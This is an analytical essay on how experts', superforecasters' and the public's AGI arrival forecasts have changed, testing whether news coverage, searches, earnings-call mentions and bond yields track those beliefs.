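The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 survey. That survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

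AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also gives an unusually full record of the AGI dates forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo since 2018 and Eli Lifland since 2021. Both worked on *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The series covers only two people, but any change in it means that one of them changed his mind.

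| Series | Who answers | How often | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | About 1,900 volunteers | Continuously | Median of April 2030 |
| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers | 2022 and 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| LEAP | Invited experts | AGI date in spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP | Superforecasters | AGI date in spring 2026 | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
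| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Two forecasters | Irregularly | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The LEAP dates are easy to misquote because they assume that AGI will exist before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median date if it happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the overall 50% date at 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

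LEAP also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers more than anything that happens between two surveys. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, researchers gave only a 20% chance of it happening by 2079, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

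The general public does most of the searching but is the hardest group to match with a forecast. In spring 2026, LEAP asked members of the public for one date. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2037. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. A single poll records beliefs at only one point in time, so an analyst can't test them against a change in attention unless the pollster repeats the question in the same words.

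### Comparing changes instead of levels

In this invented example, a newspaper's coverage of AGI grows every quarter and a group of forecasters keeps bringing its date forward.

| Quarter | Articles | Median forecast | Articles added | Years brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2050 | – | – |
| 2 | 14 | 2048 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2044 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 22 | 2042 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 24 | 2038 | 2 | 4 |
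| 6 | 30 | 2036 | 6 | 2 |

More articles went with earlier forecast dates, with a correlation of −0.98, but any other quantity that grew steadily over those 18 months would correlate with the forecasts about as well. The quarterly changes in the last two columns show the opposite pattern. The forecasters moved their date most in the quarters when coverage grew least, with a correlation of −0.91. Someone who used growth in this newspaper's coverage to guess when the forecasters were changing their minds would therefore usually pick the wrong quarter.

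The comparison also needs forecasts made by the same kind of people at the same time. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2027. The 21-year gap could come from differences between the groups or from events between the two forecasts, including the release of ChatGPT.

Some sources give an arrival date and others give the years remaining. Someone who predicted 2030 in 2020 and still predicts 2030 in 2026 hasn't changed their forecast, but the wait has shrunk from ten years to four. A chart of years remaining slopes downwards even if nobody changes their mind, so it is better to compare dates.

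The order of events can narrow down the explanations. If forecasters change their predicted dates before news coverage changes, the coverage can't have persuaded them. If coverage changes first, it may have persuaded them, but forecasters and journalists may also be reacting to the same event at different speeds. Surveys taken months apart usually can't show which changed first. Earnings calls also lag, because a company that changes its plans in October may not mention it until late January.

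### Google searches and Pew's "heard a lot"

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, May 2026) compared Google searches with survey answers as part of a study of how the public responds to AI patents. Rafe and Das collected monthly US figures for 20 search terms from 2014 to 2023. The terms included "machine learning", "self-driving car", "deepfake" and "ChatGPT", but not "AGI" or "superintelligence". They put the terms on a common scale and combined them into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the terms' variation as possible. The index captured 58.8% of that variation.

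To check the index, they compared it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, which they describe as giving the index face validity. But Pew's data provided only three points in time. The usual test of whether a correlation could be chance uses

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and n the number of points. Here t = 0.57 × √1 / √(1 − 0.325), or about 0.69. With three points there is one degree of freedom, and the probability of a result at least this strong by chance is

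p = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(t) ≈ 0.61

If searches and awareness were unrelated, three points would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.57 about 61% of the time. With three points, the correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to pass the usual 5% threshold. A correlation of 0.57 would pass with 13 independent points.

The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence either way. Even a strong result would have been about awareness rather than arrival dates, and Rafe and Das caution that Google Trends captures attention but not attitudes.

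### Spring 2022: dates move before the public notices

Metaculus has the most useful forecasts for comparing beliefs with attention over several years. These are the published values of its AGI median:

| When | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022 | 2036 |
| March 2023 | About 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | About 2031 |
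| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 |

The early values are second-hand, and other accounts contradict them. 80,000 Hours puts the 2020 median at 50 years away, and The Decoder reports that forecasters in mid-2022 expected a date of mid-2057, only months after others had recorded 2036. The forecast history, which can be downloaded from Metaculus, would be a better source for serious work than what people wrote about it.

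In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) reported on 12 April that the median forecast for AGI had moved six years earlier, and guessed that recent research papers were the reason. In the comments, the economist Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined, noting that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

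Newcomers could explain a good part of the change. Suppose Metaculus took a simple median and all 70 newcomers gave very early dates. The new median would have 177 forecasters on either side. The early side would consist of the 70 newcomers and 107 existing forecasters, so the median would fall to roughly the 38th percentile of the original group's dates. The published date would move even though no existing forecaster had changed their mind. Whether it could move by six years depends on how widely the original answers were spread.

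Some evidence suggests that people did change their minds. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to about 2050 in July 2022, because AI had done better than he expected on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Kokotajlo stayed at 2029, but he had already expected rapid progress. A separate question, from Metaculus (2020), asked users to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When it closed in late April, the users' median guess was May 2035. The answer was June 2030, so either the top forecasters already had much earlier dates than others realised, or they moved to earlier dates in May and June.

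Public attention to AGI seems to have been slight at the time. The 18 news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied published only 15 articles mentioning AGI in the six months before ChatGPT's release. That period began in June, just after the forecasts moved, and there is no comparable count for the spring. Searches for AI in general grew after DALL-E 2 was released that April, but the new image generator is a more likely cause than a few research papers.

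Among people who followed AI closely, though, attention rose sharply. One commenter on Leong's post noticed that about 60 forecasters had joined within a few days, and suspected that excitement over the papers and some panic on related forums had drawn them in. The number of people who answer a forecasting question is also a measure of attention, and for this small group it moved together with the predicted arrival date.

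A flat count of news articles or searches is therefore poor evidence that nobody's expectations have changed. A few hundred specialists can shift their expected arrival dates for AGI by years without visibly changing a national total.

### Early 2023: attention and dates move together

The months after ChatGPT's release are the best example of attention and belief moving together. American searches for OpenAI rose about 15-fold, and monthly articles on AI rose about sixfold. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported on 24 March that forecasters' median date for AGI was about ten years away, and that they expected "weak AGI", which has to pass easier tests, in little more than two. By the middle of 2023, the median date for AGI was October 2031.

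However, the size of the changes doesn't fit a simple link between attention and belief. The Metaculus median came forward by 11 years between October 2021 and April 2022, when few people outside the field were paying attention. It moved only about five more years over roughly the next 14 months, which included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause. If attention were a good gauge of belief, the median should have moved more in the second period.

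The AI Impacts surveys show a bigger shift, of 13 years. But with one survey before ChatGPT and one after, they can't show when the researchers changed their minds, or whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a year of steady progress was responsible. The respondents may also have differed, since new authors publish every year.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI's arrival fell from 2029 to 2027 by December 2022. The AI Futures Project links this to his joining OpenAI, where he could see non-public work. Lifland's median fell from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. Neither explanation includes news coverage.

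In early 2023, the public most likely searched more and forecasters brought their dates forward for the same reason, which is that AI systems had become visibly more capable. In such a period, a rise in attention does accompany a change in belief, but an analyst could have inferred that change from the release of GPT-4 itself.

### Late 2025: record mentions and later dates

In the second half of 2025, the counts and beliefs about arrival dates moved in opposite directions. The table compares Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates with FactSet's first published count of S&P 500 earnings calls that mentioned "AI" in the same season.

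| | Spring 2025 | Summer 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |
| Calls mentioning "AI" | 210 | 287 | 306 | 331 |

The last three counts were all records when FactSet published them. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's date moved later by more than two years and Lifland's by about four. The Metaculus median also moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how short forecasts spread through the AI world early in 2025, after OpenAI released models that work through problems step by step, and how forecasts later lengthened again.

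The forecasters' reasons had little to do with what executives discuss on calls. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated probability of full automation of AI research before 2028 because 2025 did not bring the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite plausible.

The main objection to using this episode as a test is that it compares how often managers mentioned "AI" with when a different group, the forecasters, expected AGI. Several executives were dropping the word "AGI" that summer, so a count of "AGI" on the same calls might have fallen as the forecasters pushed their dates back. No published series shows whether it did. The episode still shows that more talk of AI by companies is not a reliable sign that informed people expect AGI sooner, although it is often treated as one.

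Some experts were also raising their expectations over a period that includes these months. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The answers don't measure when people expect AGI to arrive, and the second survey took place after forecasts of its arrival had begun to move earlier again.

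Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how quickly opinion turned. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he praised them as tools that were shaking up his profession. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. But the share of S&P 500 calls that mentioned AI had stopped rising, at about 68%. Forecast dates had moved later while the count was setting records, then moved earlier while it was flat.

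The latest change came in November 2026, when METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite this estimate as their biggest single reason for expecting an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who revised their views in response to METR's report, along with many sceptics. Because these revisions share a source, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent revisions would.

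News reports of such changes also need checking. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers misreported its January 2026 update. *AI 2027* was named after the year its authors then thought most likely, but their medians were later. Articles that compared that year with a new median exaggerated the change. An analyst who codes articles for predicted dates would record the exaggerated change unless she checked the forecasters' own figures.

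### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so some economists have looked for beliefs about AI in bond markets. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish start from a standard model of saving:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ reflects people's impatience, including the chance that they won't live to spend their savings. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

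Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and investors expect growth of 2% a year. The real interest rate is then 3%. If they expect AGI to raise growth to 10%, they have less reason to save for a future in which they'll be rich anyway, and the rate rises to 11%. If they instead expect a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, and the rate rises to 8%. Expecting either outcome soon should push up long-term real rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in early 2023, when rates were low, and concluded that markets did not expect such AI in the coming decades.

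The argument doesn't depend on survey answers, but it does require large investors to have thought about AGI and acted on their views. Someone who expects extinction has no obvious way to profit from being right. Interest rates also respond to ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks, any of which could hide the effect of a modest change in beliefs about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to reduce that problem by looking only at the days around the release of new AI models. According to the summary of their result in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields on long-term American government bonds fell around releases by leading laboratories. Together, the releases of 2023 and 2024 left yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%.

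By Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's reasoning, a fall in yields would mean that investors thought enormous growth or extinction had become less likely, even though each release drew a great deal of attention. This is possible because prices respond to surprises. If investors had expected a better model, a release could make AGI seem further away even while it was widely discussed. Many people reacted to GPT-5 in much this way in August 2025.

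The result may be too fragile to support this interpretation, though. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reproduces the fall for the original releases, but finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When both kinds of release are included, the cumulative effect is much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may see the two kinds of model differently, perhaps because they expect the profits to go to different companies. With so few releases, ordinary movements in the bond market may also have produced part of the pattern.

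Neither study is a sound basis for converting attention into an arrival date for AGI. A bond yield combines expectations about growth, inflation and risk over many years, so the same yield can fit very different dates.

### The best case for reading belief from attention

A defender of attention measures can argue that people search for AI, write about it and revise their forecasts for largely the same reason, which is that AI systems keep improving. If most bursts of attention follow real advances, a rise in the count should usually mean that forecast arrival dates have moved closer, as in early 2023.

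Counts also rise for reasons unrelated to progress, such as the American tax season, President Trump's renaming order and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Disappointing news can attract as much attention as good news but move forecasts in the opposite direction. An analyst can exclude the obvious cases by reading what people were searching for or writing about, but she is then relying on the content rather than the count.

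When a company backs its talk with spending, as Meta does, its statements deserve more weight than a passing mention in a press release. A company is unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars merely to sound fashionable.

But data centres can earn money even if AGI never arrives, and executives have incentives to promote AGI whatever they expect. A commitment that makes sense only if AGI arrives by a certain time would reveal more about their beliefs. For example, a company might cancel its graduate recruitment for 2030 because it expects AI to do the work. Commitments like this would be worth collecting, though researchers won't find them by counting words on earnings calls.

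Coverage might also change beliefs directly. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about AI catastrophe make readers more worried about catastrophe, and repeated exposure to claims that AGI is near might similarly make people expect it sooner. If so, coverage would rise before public beliefs changed and could help predict the change. But greater worry doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI sooner, and the little evidence on the public's expectations suggests that they change slowly. On LEAP's impact scale, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while company talk about AI reached new records.

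Nine months may be too short for coverage to have much effect, and a scale for AI's impact could miss a change in when people expect AGI. A direct test would be to survey the same few thousand people every three months, asking each for the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely and how much they have read or searched about AGI since the last survey. The survey would use one fixed definition of AGI and allow "never" as an answer. This would show whether people who paid more attention changed their dates more than the others, and in which direction. Repeating the questions would also help show whether the reading came before the change or after it.
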